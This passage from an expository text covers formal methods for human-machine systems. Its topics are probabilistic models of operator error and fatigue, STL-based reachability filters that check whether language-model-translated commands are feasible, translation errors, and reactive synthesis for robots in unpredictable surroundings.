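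A simpler option is to model only a few aspects of the operator's mind. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) models the operator as having a cognitive state that changes in response to events, such as the controller's request for attention. The operator's current workload and attention affect whether they grant the request, and control can pass to them only in certain states.

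### How a 1 percent slip rate adds up

Probabilistic models add numbers. The simplest is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state.

Suppose a nurse has a 1 percent chance of a slip at each step of a procedure, whatever happened at the other steps. The 1 percent is an assumption for the sake of the example. The chance of getting through n steps without a slip is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one slip is:

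1 − 0.99ⁿ

For ten steps, this is 9.6 percent. Now add one confirmation step at the end, at which the nurse compares all the settings with the prescription and corrects any error. If the nurse fails to do this properly 1 percent of the time, an error gets through only when there was a slip and the confirmation failed too:

0.096 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1 percent

| Steps | At least one slip | Error remains after a confirmation that fails 1% of the time | Error remains after a confirmation that fails 50% of the time |
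|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.18% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.39% | 19.7% |

The last column matters because the two failures may have a common cause. A nurse who skipped the delay because of an interruption may still be distracted during the review. Similarly, the hourly position plots on the Royal Majesty failed as a confirmation step because they shared the GPS receiver's error.

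In the pump study, the model checker showed that overlooking the delay twice leads to a wrong prescription. If each oversight has a 1 percent chance and the two are independent, this happens once in 10,000 treatments. For a hospital that programs pumps 100 times a day, that is about once every 100 days.

### A drone and its tired operator

Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to a surveillance drone. The drone mostly flies itself along a network of roads with six waypoints, while an operator steers its camera. If a picture is bad, the drone circles the waypoint so the operator can try again. At three of the waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator also chooses which road the drone takes next. Some roads pass through restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary may detect the drone.

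The operator is a Markov chain with three characteristics:

- **Workload** is low or high, with a probability of 50 percent each.
- **Proficiency** is the probability of taking a good picture. In the main example, this is 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload.
- **Fatigue** sets in after a certain number of pictures, T, and multiplies both probabilities by a factor f. In the main example, T is 10 and f is 0.7.

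The drone is modeled as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices added. In each state, the controller picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next states. The combined model of drone and operator has around 60,000 states. The program PRISM then computes a strategy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the best expected result.

With these numbers averaged over workload, a fresh operator takes a good picture 85 percent of the time and a tired one 59.5 percent. If workload varies independently from one attempt to the next, a fresh operator needs about 1.2 attempts per waypoint and a tired one about 1.7. Each circle takes 10 time units, so fatigue adds about five time units per waypoint, compared with the 60 it takes to fly to a neighboring point. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that the operator's choice of roads had the largest effect on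 the mission and that fatigue had less effect than proficiency.

The operator's choice of roads can change the best flight plan. In one mission, the drone starts at waypoint 1 and has to visit waypoints 2 and 6 on as little fuel as possible. If the operator always avoids restricted zones, the best plan is to visit waypoint 6 first, return through waypoint 1 and finish at waypoint 2, which takes 8 units of fuel. If the operator is more willing to enter the zones, the best plan is to visit waypoint 2 first and continue directly to waypoint 6, which takes 5 units but crosses a restricted zone.

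The operator can also use the model to see how much longer a safer mission takes. With the main example's proficiency values, a mission to the same three waypoints takes at least about 400 time units on average and makes an average of 0.75 visits to restricted zones. Avoiding the zones altogether raises the average time to at least 1,040 units.

Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators and describe their inputs as "fictional numbers", chosen to agree with general trends in research on human performance. For example, in one study, people watching for rare signals began to respond less often after as little as three minutes, and their response rates leveled off at 70 to 80 percent of the initial value. So the results demonstrate the method but do not predict how long any real mission would take.

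### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

PRISM can compute exact answers for the drone because the model has only 60,000 states. Many models of people are much larger or contain quantities that change continuously. A hybrid automaton switches between separate states, such as walking and resting, and uses equations to describe how quantities such as position change within each state. Livia Lestingi and colleagues have used hybrid automata to model people together with service robots. In their models, a person's fatigue rises during activity and falls during rest.

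No algorithm can exhaustively search every possible hybrid automaton. Statistical model checking avoids the search by simulating the model many times, drawing each random event according to its probability, and checking every run against the specification. The share of runs that satisfy the specification estimates the true probability of satisfying it. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes the results as approximate but with statistical guarantees of their accuracy.

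A standard formula gives a sufficient number of runs. For the estimate to be within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at most δ that it is not, it is enough to simulate

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For a margin of one percentage point and 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, which gives 18,445 runs. The size of the model does not appear in the formula, although a larger model may take longer to simulate. A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many runs. This makes rare failures expensive to estimate: a margin of one percentage point says little about an error that occurs in 0.1 percent of treatments.

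According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the technique works particularly well for models without open choices and for properties that concern a limited period. Open choices are a problem because a simulator has to pick one action at every step. If the model specifies only that the operator may turn left or right, the simulator needs a rule for choosing, and that rule may never produce the worst sequence of actions.

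### How much to assume about the operator

Feng and colleagues also studied a version of the drone mission that assigns no probabilities to the operator's choice of roads. They modeled it as a stochastic game between the drone and the operator, in which the drone's strategy has to meet the specification whatever strategy the operator follows. If they had left the operator's choices open in the Markov decision process, the algorithm would have made those choices in the drone's favor.

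Assuming the worst case can make the guarantee impossible. An operator with full control at the checkpoints could send the drone around waypoints 2, 6 and 5 forever, so that it never visits the rest. Feng and colleagues consider this assumption appropriate when designers cannot or will not restrict what the operator does, though they do not suppose that operators are hostile.

Their remedy is the weak assumption that, at each checkpoint, the operator leaves the choice to the drone with a fixed probability. If this probability is 10 percent, the chance that the operator makes all of the first 50 choices is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Designers could measure the probability during training, and it does not depend on a particular map. The more often the operator delegates, the sooner the drone can be expected to finish.

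Fitted models, by contrast, give better guarantees because they assume more, but those assumptions may be wrong for the next person. If the cautious operator takes over a drone that has the 5-unit plan, the plan fails at waypoint 2, where this operator sends the drone down a different road. In the ten-step procedure, if the next nurse slips 3 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the chance of a remaining error rises from 0.1 to 0.8 percent, because the higher rate affects both the steps and the confirmation step that checks them.

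More data can improve a model of human behavior. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes how hidden Markov models, which represent an operator's unobserved state, have been used to predict what supervisors of unmanned vehicles will do next. Designers can also update the model's probabilities during operation. But a model of one group of operators may still fail for another, and only trials with real people can show whether it does.

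An analyst can specify a range of behavior that is wider than a single fitted model but narrower than the worst case. At a checkpoint with three roads, an operator's habits amount to three probabilities that add up to 1. All such combinations form a triangle, with "always road X", "always road Y" and "always road Z" at its corners. The worst-case model allows the whole triangle, while a fitted model allows one point. Feng and colleagues propose a smaller triangle inside the large one, with corners taken from data on operators' behavior. The guarantee for a plan computed over this region holds for every operator whose habits stay within it. If the guarantee is too weak, the analyst can find the corner that limits it and collect more data on whether anybody behaves that way. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a related class, uncertain Markov models, which represent the uncertainty from estimating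 a model from data.

How much an analyst must assume about the operator depends partly on the machine. The zero-delay property of the simplified Ipump required no assumptions about the nurse, because the pump rejected the dangerous setting. Matching the prescription still depended on the nurse at every step, although the compulsory review reduced that dependence. A worst-case proof is often possible and worthwhile when a machine can refuse an unsafe action by itself. But when success requires the operator's cooperation, as in the drone mission, the analyst has to make assumptions about the operator and should state them as part of the guarantee.

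## How can a machine check that a command is physically achievable?

A command is feasible if the machine can complete it from its present state within its physical limits. A vehicle can decline an infeasible command, no matter who gives it, but only if it can determine that the command is infeasible before setting off.

Suppose an operator tells a small drone with a top speed of 2 m/s to reach a point 10 meters away within 6 seconds. In still air the drone can cover 12 meters in that time, so the command is feasible. Against a headwind of 0.5 m/s it covers only 9 meters and arrives too late.

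Simple arithmetic is enough to check a command for one drone flying in a straight line. Real commands also involve obstacles, several destinations and vehicles that cannot change speed instantly. Checking these commands requires a formal language for distances and deadlines, and a method for finding every state from which the machine can succeed.

### Distances and deadlines in a formula

Linear temporal logic describes the order of events. Signal temporal logic (STL) can also specify their timing and refer to measured quantities such as distance or speed. STL formulas are built from comparisons such as p ≥ 10, where p is the drone's distance from its starting point in meters. The operators G (always), F (eventually) and U (until) take time windows, measured here in seconds from the present, so F[0,6] φ means that φ holds at some moment in the next 6 seconds. The drone's command is written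 F[0,6](p ≥ 10).

A flight either satisfies this formula or violates it, and STL's robustness score measures by how much. A few rules define the score.

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| p ≥ c | p − c |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest robustness of φ in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest robustness of φ in the window |

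A flight satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. At full speed in still air, the drone reaches 12 meters, so its score is 12 − 10 = 2. Against the headwind, the score is 9 − 10 = −1.

If the operator also tells the drone to stay at least 1 meter from a wall, and it passes the wall at 1.3 meters, that part of the command scores 0.3. The whole command also scores 0.3, because "and" takes the smaller value. The score therefore reflects whichever part comes closest to failing. But if one part is in meters and another in meters per second, the comparison depends on the choice of units.

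### Working backward from the deadline

Robustness describes one flight, but a feasibility check has to cover every flight the controller could choose and every disturbance the drone could meet. Reachability analysis does this by computing a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the drone can reach a target within a time limit despite bounded disturbances. A command to reach the target is feasible if the drone's current state is inside the tube.

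For the drone, the tube consists of all positions from which it can still get to the 10-meter mark in the time left.

| Time left | Tube in still air | Tube with wind of up to 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | p ≥ −2 | p ≥ 1 |
| 4 s | p ≥ 2 | p ≥ 4 |
| 2 s | p ≥ 6 | p ≥ 7 |
| 0 s | p ≥ 10 | p ≥ 10 |

The drone starts at p = 0 with 6 seconds left, which is inside the first tube and one meter outside the second. Because it is outside the second tube, it is not guaranteed to arrive in time, but it will if the headwind stays below a third of a meter per second.

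A state has to include everything that limits what the machine can do next. If the drone can accelerate at only 0.5 m/s² and starts from a hover, it takes 4 seconds and 4 meters to reach top speed. It covers another 4 meters in the remaining 2 seconds, so it is 2 meters short even in still air. The tube for this drone has to include velocity as well as position. It contains the state of passing the starting point at full speed, but not the state of hovering there.

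To compute a tube, an algorithm assigns each state a value, which is the best robustness the controller can secure against the worst disturbance. It starts at the deadline, where the value is the robustness at that moment, and works backward in small time steps. These steps approximate a differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) models the disturbance as an opponent who knows the controller's current input, while the controller knows only the state so far. For "always avoid the obstacle", the algorithm finds the states from which the disturbance can force a collision, and the remaining states are feasible.

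The calculation is computationally demanding because the algorithm usually works on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid for a vehicle described by two position and two velocity variables has 100 million points, and a grid for six variables has a trillion. Approximations are therefore common. According to *pyspect* (2025), which presents a toolbox for building such checks from temporal-logic formulas, the computed set is typically either larger or smaller than the true one. A smaller set is safer for approving commands because every state in it is feasible, but it causes the machine to reject some commands that it could have carried out.

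### A filter between the operator and the vehicle

Few operators can write STL. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, let the operator type a command in ordinary language and put a feasibility filter between the translation and the vehicle. The process has five steps:

1. A language model translates the command into an STL formula and defines the regions on the map that the formula mentions.
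2. The filter splits the formula into parts joined by "and".
3. For each part, it computes a tube and checks whether the vehicle's present state lies inside.
4. If every part passes, an optimizer plans a path.
5. If any part fails, the filter rejects the command and passes the failed parts to the language model, which explains the problem to the operator.

To test the last step, Choi and colleagues took a feasible mission and changed one part so that the vehicle had to be in two separate areas at once. The tube for the changed part was empty, and the filter identified that part as the only infeasible one. The language model then generated a message for the operator explaining that the areas were far apart and suggesting visiting them separately or dropping one. Finding a good replacement for a rejected command is a separate problem.

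The main test used a virtual school bus on a ten-by-ten-unit map. The bus had to visit three pick-up points in any order and return to its start, leaving at 8:30 and finishing within 30 minutes. The map showed a school zone, closed daily from 8 to 9, and a construction zone where work would begin the next day.

The third pick-up point is in the top right corner of the map. An obstacle blocks the way in from the left, and the school zone fills the whole width below. The bus cannot reach the point until 9:00, so the mission is impossible.

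Choi and colleagues prompted three language models, all since superseded, to translate the mission and assess its feasibility. GPT-4o rated it feasible because the pick-up point is outside the school zone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 both rated it challenging but potentially feasible. The filter rejected all three translations. GPT-4o's answer addressed whether the destination was off limits, but a tube calculation also tests whether any route leads there.

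This result also depended on the filter's map data. "Reach the third pick-up point" and "stay out of the school zone" are each achievable alone, and they conflict only when the closed zone is treated as an obstacle on the way to the pick-up point. The filter includes the map's obstacles when it computes its tubes.

Rejecting one impossible mission is weak evidence that the filter works, since a filter that rejected everything would have done the same. The filter also accepted a feasible mission, which a quadrotor then flew, but a handful of missions is too few to establish an error rate.

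### Can the language model check feasibility by itself?

Newer models are better at planning, but their plans still need a separate check. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) tested nine models on planning routes in space and time. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 30.5 percent of the hard cases on the first attempt and 59.5 percent within five attempts with feedback. The weaker models often failed to connect a car to its destination, while the stronger models' errors mostly involved interactions between routes.

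Recognizing that no plan exists seems to be especially hard for language-model agents. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave such agents unsolvable tasks in 360 episodes, and they recognized the problem in only 32 (8.9 percent). Thirteen of those detections came from a single task, in which no gripper could pick up a ball. In 1,440 episodes with solvable tasks, only one agent wrongly claimed that there was no plan. An operator therefore has reason to take such an agent's report that a task is impossible seriously, but the fact that an agent starts a task is very weak evidence that the task can be done.

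Robots show the same tendency. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) compiled 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0 percent of them. With better prompts, the rate rose to 93.6 percent for a Google robotics model and 88.6 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini. All these instructions deserved a refusal, so the rates do not show how often the same prompts would make a model refuse something it could do.

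Some robots run on models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movement, with no separate plan to inspect. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested two of these models with impossible instructions in 400 episodes. The robots never held still, and in most episodes they completed some other task instead.

### What splitting the formula gains and costs

The filter splits formulas so that it can check the parts in parallel and identify which one fails. It uses three rules to split them (time windows omitted).

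| Original | After the split | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| G(φ and ψ) | G φ and G ψ | same meaning |
| φ U ψ | G φ and F ψ | stricter |
| F(φ and ψ) | G φ and F ψ | stricter |

Splitting the formula also speeds up path planning. For a 30-second quadrotor mission, the optimizer took 285.85 seconds with the original formula and 40.67 seconds after the first two rules were used to split it.

In another mission, Choi and colleagues compared the rules over 100 runs. Planning took an average of 54.4 seconds with the original formula, 23.9 seconds with the first rule alone, 25.2 with the first two and 28.6 with all three. All of the gain in speed therefore came from the first rule, which is exact, and the two stricter rules slightly reduced it. However, the stricter rules produce smaller parts, which help to locate a fault.

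The stricter rules can also make the filter reject commands that the vehicle could carry out. Suppose a drone with a 20-minute battery must stay airborne until it reaches a landing pad ten minutes away, and must get there within 30 minutes. The drone can do this, but the second rule turns "airborne until at the pad" into "airborne for the whole 30 minutes" and "at the pad at some point", and the battery cannot last that long. Similarly, if a vehicle must be in the left half of the map when it reaches a goal, the third rule splits the formula so that the vehicle must be in the left half all the time, and a vehicle that starts on the right fails at once.

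False rejections of this kind are safe as long as doing nothing is safe. A designer could limit them by using only the exact rule to decide and applying the stricter rules afterward to explain a rejection.

### Two goals in opposite directions

False approvals are more worrying. Imagine that the drone, in still air, has to visit one point 10 meters to the east and another 10 meters to the west, both within 6 seconds:

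F[0,6](at east) and F[0,6](at west)

The drone can reach each point in 5 seconds, so its state is inside both tubes and both parts of the command pass. But flying to one point and then the other covers 30 meters and takes 15 seconds. Checking the parts separately therefore gives the wrong answer for any deadline of at least 5 seconds but less than 15.

Choi and colleagues concede in a footnote that two parts of a command may each be feasible even though no controller can satisfy both. The optimizer would then presumably fail to find a path, so the drone might never take off. But the filter would have approved the command, and it could not identify which part the operator should change.

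*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes the same weakness in SayCan, which estimates separately whether each of a robot's skills would succeed. Such estimates can fail to account for dependencies between steps, so a later system, Text2Motion, also checks the geometry of the whole sequence.

Chen and colleagues check whether a command is achievable by planning backward from the last goal. Suppose the drone has a deadline of 16 seconds and flies east first. The trip from the east point to the west point takes 10 seconds, so the drone must reach the east point with at least 10 seconds left. This gives the first goal its own deadline, 6 seconds after the start, which the drone can meet because it needs only 5. If the overall deadline were 6 seconds, the drone would have to be at the east point 4 seconds before receiving the command.

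This procedure provably yields exactly the feasible states for goals in a fixed order, even with bounded disturbances. With wind of up to 0.5 m/s, the drone's guaranteed speed is 1.5 m/s, so the round trip can take 20 seconds. The guarantee has to cover a gusty wind that opposes the drone on both legs, which a steady wind could not do.

If a command leaves the order of its goals open, the algorithm can try every order and accept the command if any of them works. *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called DeepSTLReach. Two goals have two possible orders, five have 120, and ten have more than 3.6 million, so each tube has to be computed quickly. The system's neural network, trained on conventionally computed tubes, produces the tubes for one mission in 0.038 seconds instead of 39.488.

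This faster method does not prove that a command is feasible, because training penalizes the network for marking infeasible states as feasible but does not rule out such errors. In a test, the network correctly classified all 100 random starting states, which at the 95 percent confidence level is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent. DeepSTLReach also assumes no disturbances, so in its present form it would approve the original 10-meter command regardless of the wind.

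Formulas that nest one temporal operator inside another, such as "within a minute, reach a spot and stay there for five seconds", are harder still to check. Rousseas and Dimarogonas (2026), in *An Operator-based approach to STL*, find that most earlier reachability methods handle at most one level of nesting. Their own method gives necessary and sufficient conditions for deeper formulas, which would avoid both false approvals and false rejections if the underlying value functions are available. They note that computing these functions for nonlinear systems remains a fundamental open problem.

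A controller may never complete a command even if the command is feasible. Without a deadline, for example, a drone can hover forever in a state from which it could still reach its goal. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows that a controller can put off a task indefinitely in this way even when its value function is correct, and constructs controllers that use the history of the run to avoid this delay.

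### Checking the plan instead of the command

Backward analysis checks whether any plan could succeed, while forward analysis computes everywhere a particular plan might lead. If the drone flies at full speed for 6 seconds in wind of up to 0.5 m/s from either direction, it ends up between 9 and 15 meters from its start. The plan is safe only if those 15 meters are free of obstacles.

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to robots steered by GPT-4o. In each cycle, the language model receives the robot's position, its distance to the goal and its laser range readings, and proposes the next few movements. A safety layer then computes the set of positions that these movements could lead to. It uses 600 steps of recorded driving and bounds on the noise and on how sharply the robot's behavior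 can vary between recorded points, so it does not need equations for the robot's dynamics.

If the computed set touches an obstacle, the safety layer tries to adjust the movements. If it cannot find a safe adjustment in time, the robot falls back on its previous plan. The safety proof relies on every approved plan ending in a full stop. The robot starts in a safe state, and from then on it either has a new safe plan or can finish the old one and stand still.

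The proof assumes that obstacles do not move, the robot senses all of them instantly, and the recorded data are sufficient. Hafez and colleagues tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and on a real model car, the JetRacer. They report no collisions. The safety check took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan.

But the theorem guarantees only safety, so a robot that stops in front of the first obstacle and stays there satisfies the guarantee even if the operator wanted it to cross the room. Hafez and colleagues mention that GPT-4o sometimes failed to produce a successful plan, depending on the wording of the prompt. Forward analysis therefore complements a feasibility check but cannot replace it.

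Both kinds of analysis depend on accurate information about the surroundings. In *MoMa-MO* (2026), a mobile robot that can push obstacles aside checks every instruction for reachability and collisions before acting. According to the paper, these checks cannot guarantee success, because the robot only estimates shapes and positions and cannot be sure how an obstacle will respond to a push. The robot therefore re-evaluates the remaining instructions after each action. An analysis can give stronger guarantees if it includes the ways the surroundings may react.

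### A correct check of the wrong formula

Even a perfect feasibility check applies to the formula and not to what the operator meant. The school-bus translations contain several errors that the rejection made harmless:

- GPT-4o barred the bus from the construction zone for the first 26 time steps, although work would begin only the next day.
- GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet expressed the return trip as F[0,60] start, "at the start at some point in the next 60 steps". The bus begins there, so it meets this requirement before it moves.
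- Llama 4 required the bus to visit the pick-up points in a fixed order, which nobody had asked for. It also nested three windows of 60 steps each, so the bus could arrive at the third point as late as step 180, an hour after the deadline.

Llama 4's formula is satisfiable if read literally, because it closes the school zone only for the first 60 steps and the bus could wait until 9:00. The filter still rejected it, presumably because it checked only the 60 steps of the mission. The operator's command did deserve rejection, but the formula as written arguably did not.

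A single misplaced operator can turn a temporary ban into a permanent one. In the quadrotor mission, the human operator told the quadrotor not to enter a certain zone before reaching the first goal. A correct formula is (not in zone) U (at goal). GPT-4o put G in front of it, which requires the condition to hold afresh at every moment. The condition is false whenever the quadrotor is inside the zone, so the quadrotor could never enter it. People make such errors too. In the mission that Choi and colleagues used to compare the splitting rules, their description opens a zone after the first goal, but their handwritten formula opens it after the second.

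Other studies have found recurring translation errors. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) found that misread timing and lost nesting each accounted for nearly half of the errors made by two simpler translation methods. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models handled most requirements well but often reversed an if-then statement in one. If "whenever there is an obstacle, stop" becomes "whenever stopped, there is an obstacle", a robot can satisfy the formula by never stopping.

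Units also cause trouble. The machine must convert "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots" to 1,800 seconds, 3,048 meters and 102.89 m/s. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the language model pass such conversions to ordinary calculation tools, so the model only has to interpret the sentence.

A more general remedy is to let the operator check the translation. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) turns each formula back into plain language and asks the user whether it is what they meant. In one example, a user wants a blind to remain closed for the next five minutes, but the model produces F ("eventually") instead of G ("always"). The user reads that the blind is closed "at some point" in that period and objects, and the model's second formula is correct.

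On 500 requirements written by experts, the best models translated about 89 percent correctly in one attempt. With restatement and correction, the four strongest models reached 98.0 to 99.2 percent. The strongest model stayed at about 90 percent when it was told only that its formula was wrong, so the content of the corrections mattered. In most of these experiments another language model played the user, but Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real people, who accepted a formula from the four strongest models in at least 92.5 percent of cases.

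An accepted formula can still be wrong. Experts examined 634 accepted formulas and found five that were wrong. If that rate held in practice, an operator who gave 100 commands a day would approve five or six wrong formulas a week.

Showing people the formula is a much weaker safeguard. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether every plan that satisfied a given STL specification would win a game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer from three options 45 percent of the time. They tended to approve specifications, even ones that allowed their side to lose, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

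Replacing the symbols with English text made no significant difference in that study, which seems to conflict with Ye and Yin's results, but the tasks differed. Ye and Yin's users compared a restatement with something they already had in mind, while Siu and colleagues asked people to work out what a specification would permit. A restatement helps readers notice a wrong word, such as "at some point" in place of "throughout", but is less likely to help them notice a consequence they have to infer. An operator who reads that the school bus will be "at the start at some point in the next 60 steps" may well accept it without noticing that the bus is already there.

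## Can a command still be met when the surroundings react?

The school zone in the bus example closed on a published timetable, so the filter could treat it as a fixed obstacle. Most surroundings are less predictable. People open and shut doors, step into a robot's path and send new commands while it is still working on the last one. To complete a command there, a robot needs a strategy that handles all of these reactions, because a single plan may fail as soon as someone shuts a door.

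A specification is satisfiable if at least one course of events fulfills it. It is realizable if some controller can fulfill it whatever the environment does within the stated assumptions. The requirement that the staircase light never go out is satisfiable because the person might leave switch 1 alone, but it is unrealizable because the person might flip it. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) recount in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* that two early attempts to construct programs from temporal logic made the mistake of testing only for satisfiability, without treating the environment as an adversary.

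### A robot, two rooms and a door

Suppose a hospital robot carries linen between a store and a ward, and its operator tells it to keep visiting both:

GF store ∧ GF ward

GF means "again and again", so at every moment the robot is in the room now or will be there later. Tumova and colleagues recommend this pattern for tasks such as regular patrols. A single door connects the two rooms, and only the staff can open it. In each step, the staff first set the door open or closed. The robot can see the door, and it then stays where it is or, if the door is open, moves to the other room. The robot starts in the store.

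The command is satisfiable, since the robot can go back and forth forever if the staff leave the door open. But it is unrealizable, because the staff may keep the door shut, and then no controller can get the robot to the ward. If the engineer adds the assumption GF open, meaning that the door is open infinitely often, the command becomes realizable. A controller can then satisfy it by sending the robot to the other room whenever the door is open.

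Small changes to the assumption or to the robot can reverse the result.

| Assumption about the door | Realizable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | The staff can keep it shut |
| F open | no | The staff can open it once and then shut it for good |
| GF open | yes | The robot crosses whenever it is open |
| GF open, but crossing takes two steps, one of them in the doorway | no | The staff can start to shut it whenever the robot enters the doorway, so the robot has to back out |
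| The same, and the door never shuts while the robot is in the doorway | yes | The robot can finish each crossing |

*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) mentions a similar case, in which a robot approaches a door too fast to stop. The robot can complete its mission only if nobody closes the door at that point.

The assumption GF open puts no limit on how long the robot waits for the door. The door could open after a minute, then a day, then a year, and the robot would still satisfy its command by crossing each time. An operator who needs linen on the ward every hour has to put a deadline in the command, and the engineer then has to add one to the assumption, for example that the door opens at least every ten minutes.

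### Synthesis as a game

An algorithm decides whether a specification is realizable by treating it as a game between the controller and the environment. They take turns, as the robot and the staff do in the example, and the controller wins if the resulting sequence of events satisfies the specification. A winning strategy is one that wins whatever the other side does.

Treating the staff as opponents is a way to cover everything they might do, even though they are not trying to keep linen from the ward. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, contrast this approach with planning, where the results of the machine's actions are certain and a fixed list of actions is enough. A controller in an unpredictable environment has to choose its next action based on what has happened so far.

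The states from which the controller has a winning strategy form the winning region. For commands that never end, this region is the counterpart of the backward reachable tube. The algorithm starts with all states and removes those from which the environment can prevent success. Without an assumption about the door, a robot in the store is not guaranteed to reach the ward, and a robot in the ward is not guaranteed to get back. The algorithm therefore removes every state, and the winning region is empty.

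The assumption GF open allows the robot to wait at the shut door. As Ehlers and colleagues explain the calculation, each move by the robot must reach its current goal, bring it closer to that goal, or wait for something that the assumptions guarantee will happen, which here is the door opening. The calculation removes no states, so the robot can start from any of them.

If there is also a shortcut through a laundry room, and the assumptions do not cover its two doors, the staff could shut the robot in. The laundry room therefore lies outside the winning region, and the synthesized controller never enters it, even when both doors are open. A robot that plans one trip at a time might well take the shortcut. Yin and colleagues warn that such repeated planning can be myopic and end in a situation with no feasible plan.

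Whether a command can be met also depends on the starting point. According to *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021), a specification of the type used in most of this work is realizable if the controller can enter a winning state however the environment may start. If the robot might start in the laundry, the command is unrealizable again.

If the controller has no winning strategy, the environment has one. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) defines this counterstrategy as one that can falsify the specification whatever the system does. For the robot without an assumption, the counterstrategy is to keep the door shut. Unlike a counterexample, which shows that one controller fails, a counterstrategy proves that every controller would fail. The engineer can then stop looking for a better controller and ask whether the staff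 would really behave that way. A counterstrategy can also help determine when to hand over to a person.

If the staff would not behave like that, the specification probably lacks an assumption, and an algorithm can propose one. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) look for an assumption that is as weak as possible. Their method first forbids as few of the environment's moves as it can, then requires the environment to make some of the remaining moves again and again. The hospital example needs only the second kind of condition, because the staff may shut the door any number of times if they keep opening it.

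### Why engineers restrict the formulas

For linear temporal logic in general, the time needed to decide realizability can grow doubly exponentially with the length n of the specification, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. This is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10. Bloem and colleagues say this result gave synthesis a reputation as hopelessly intractable and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

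Their alternative is a restricted class of specifications called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Its core is an implication:

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

The assumptions are on the left and the guarantees on the right. If every p is true again and again, the controller must make every q true again and again. A full specification also includes conditions for the start and rules for each step. For the robot that takes two steps to cross, it looks like this:

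| Part | Assumptions about the door | Guarantees for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | It is shut | It is in the store |
| Every step | It does not shut while the robot is in the doorway | It enters the doorway only if the door is open |
| Again and again | It is open | It visits the store, and it visits the ward |

For m assumptions and n guarantees of the "again and again" type and a model with N states, the work is at most proportional to m × n × N², so doubling the number of states quadruples this upper bound. State explosion is still a problem, but Ehlers and colleagues took only about 28 seconds on a laptop processor to solve a game with about two million states, in which a robot patrols a maze with a door and a moving obstacle.

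GR(1) cannot express everything that linear temporal logic can, though Bloem and colleagues argue that many practical specifications fit. In one of their examples, an elevator must eventually answer every call, may go up only if somebody has pressed a button, and must return to the first floor when nobody is calling. Passengers can press any buttons in any order. The specification assumes that no calls are waiting at the start, and that each call stays active until the elevator reaches that floor and then ends. A controller that meets this specification exists. An engineer can make sure the assumptions are true, because they concern how the buttons are wired rather than how passengers behave.

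### Requirements for a robot that dresses people

Somebody has to write a specification before anybody can check whether it is realizable. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) wrote one for a robot that helps a person get dressed. They started from 146 requirements in ordinary English, which three of them, with other colleagues, had earlier derived from hazards such as a person moving into the robot's path. Other work on the same task checks a model of the task while the robot operates.

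They used NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET. The user writes each requirement in a restricted form of English with set places for the condition, the component, the timing and the response, and FRET translates it into temporal logic. For example, the requirement that the robot stop when it loses track of the person became:

Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

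The team turned the 146 requirements into 117 unique formal ones by splitting those that contained several obligations and merging those that described the same behavior. One requirement about a person obstructing the robot's path became three. The first, which requires the robot to pause and remind the person to keep still when it detects a potential collision, was identical to a requirement from another stage of dressing. The process took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the dressing task.

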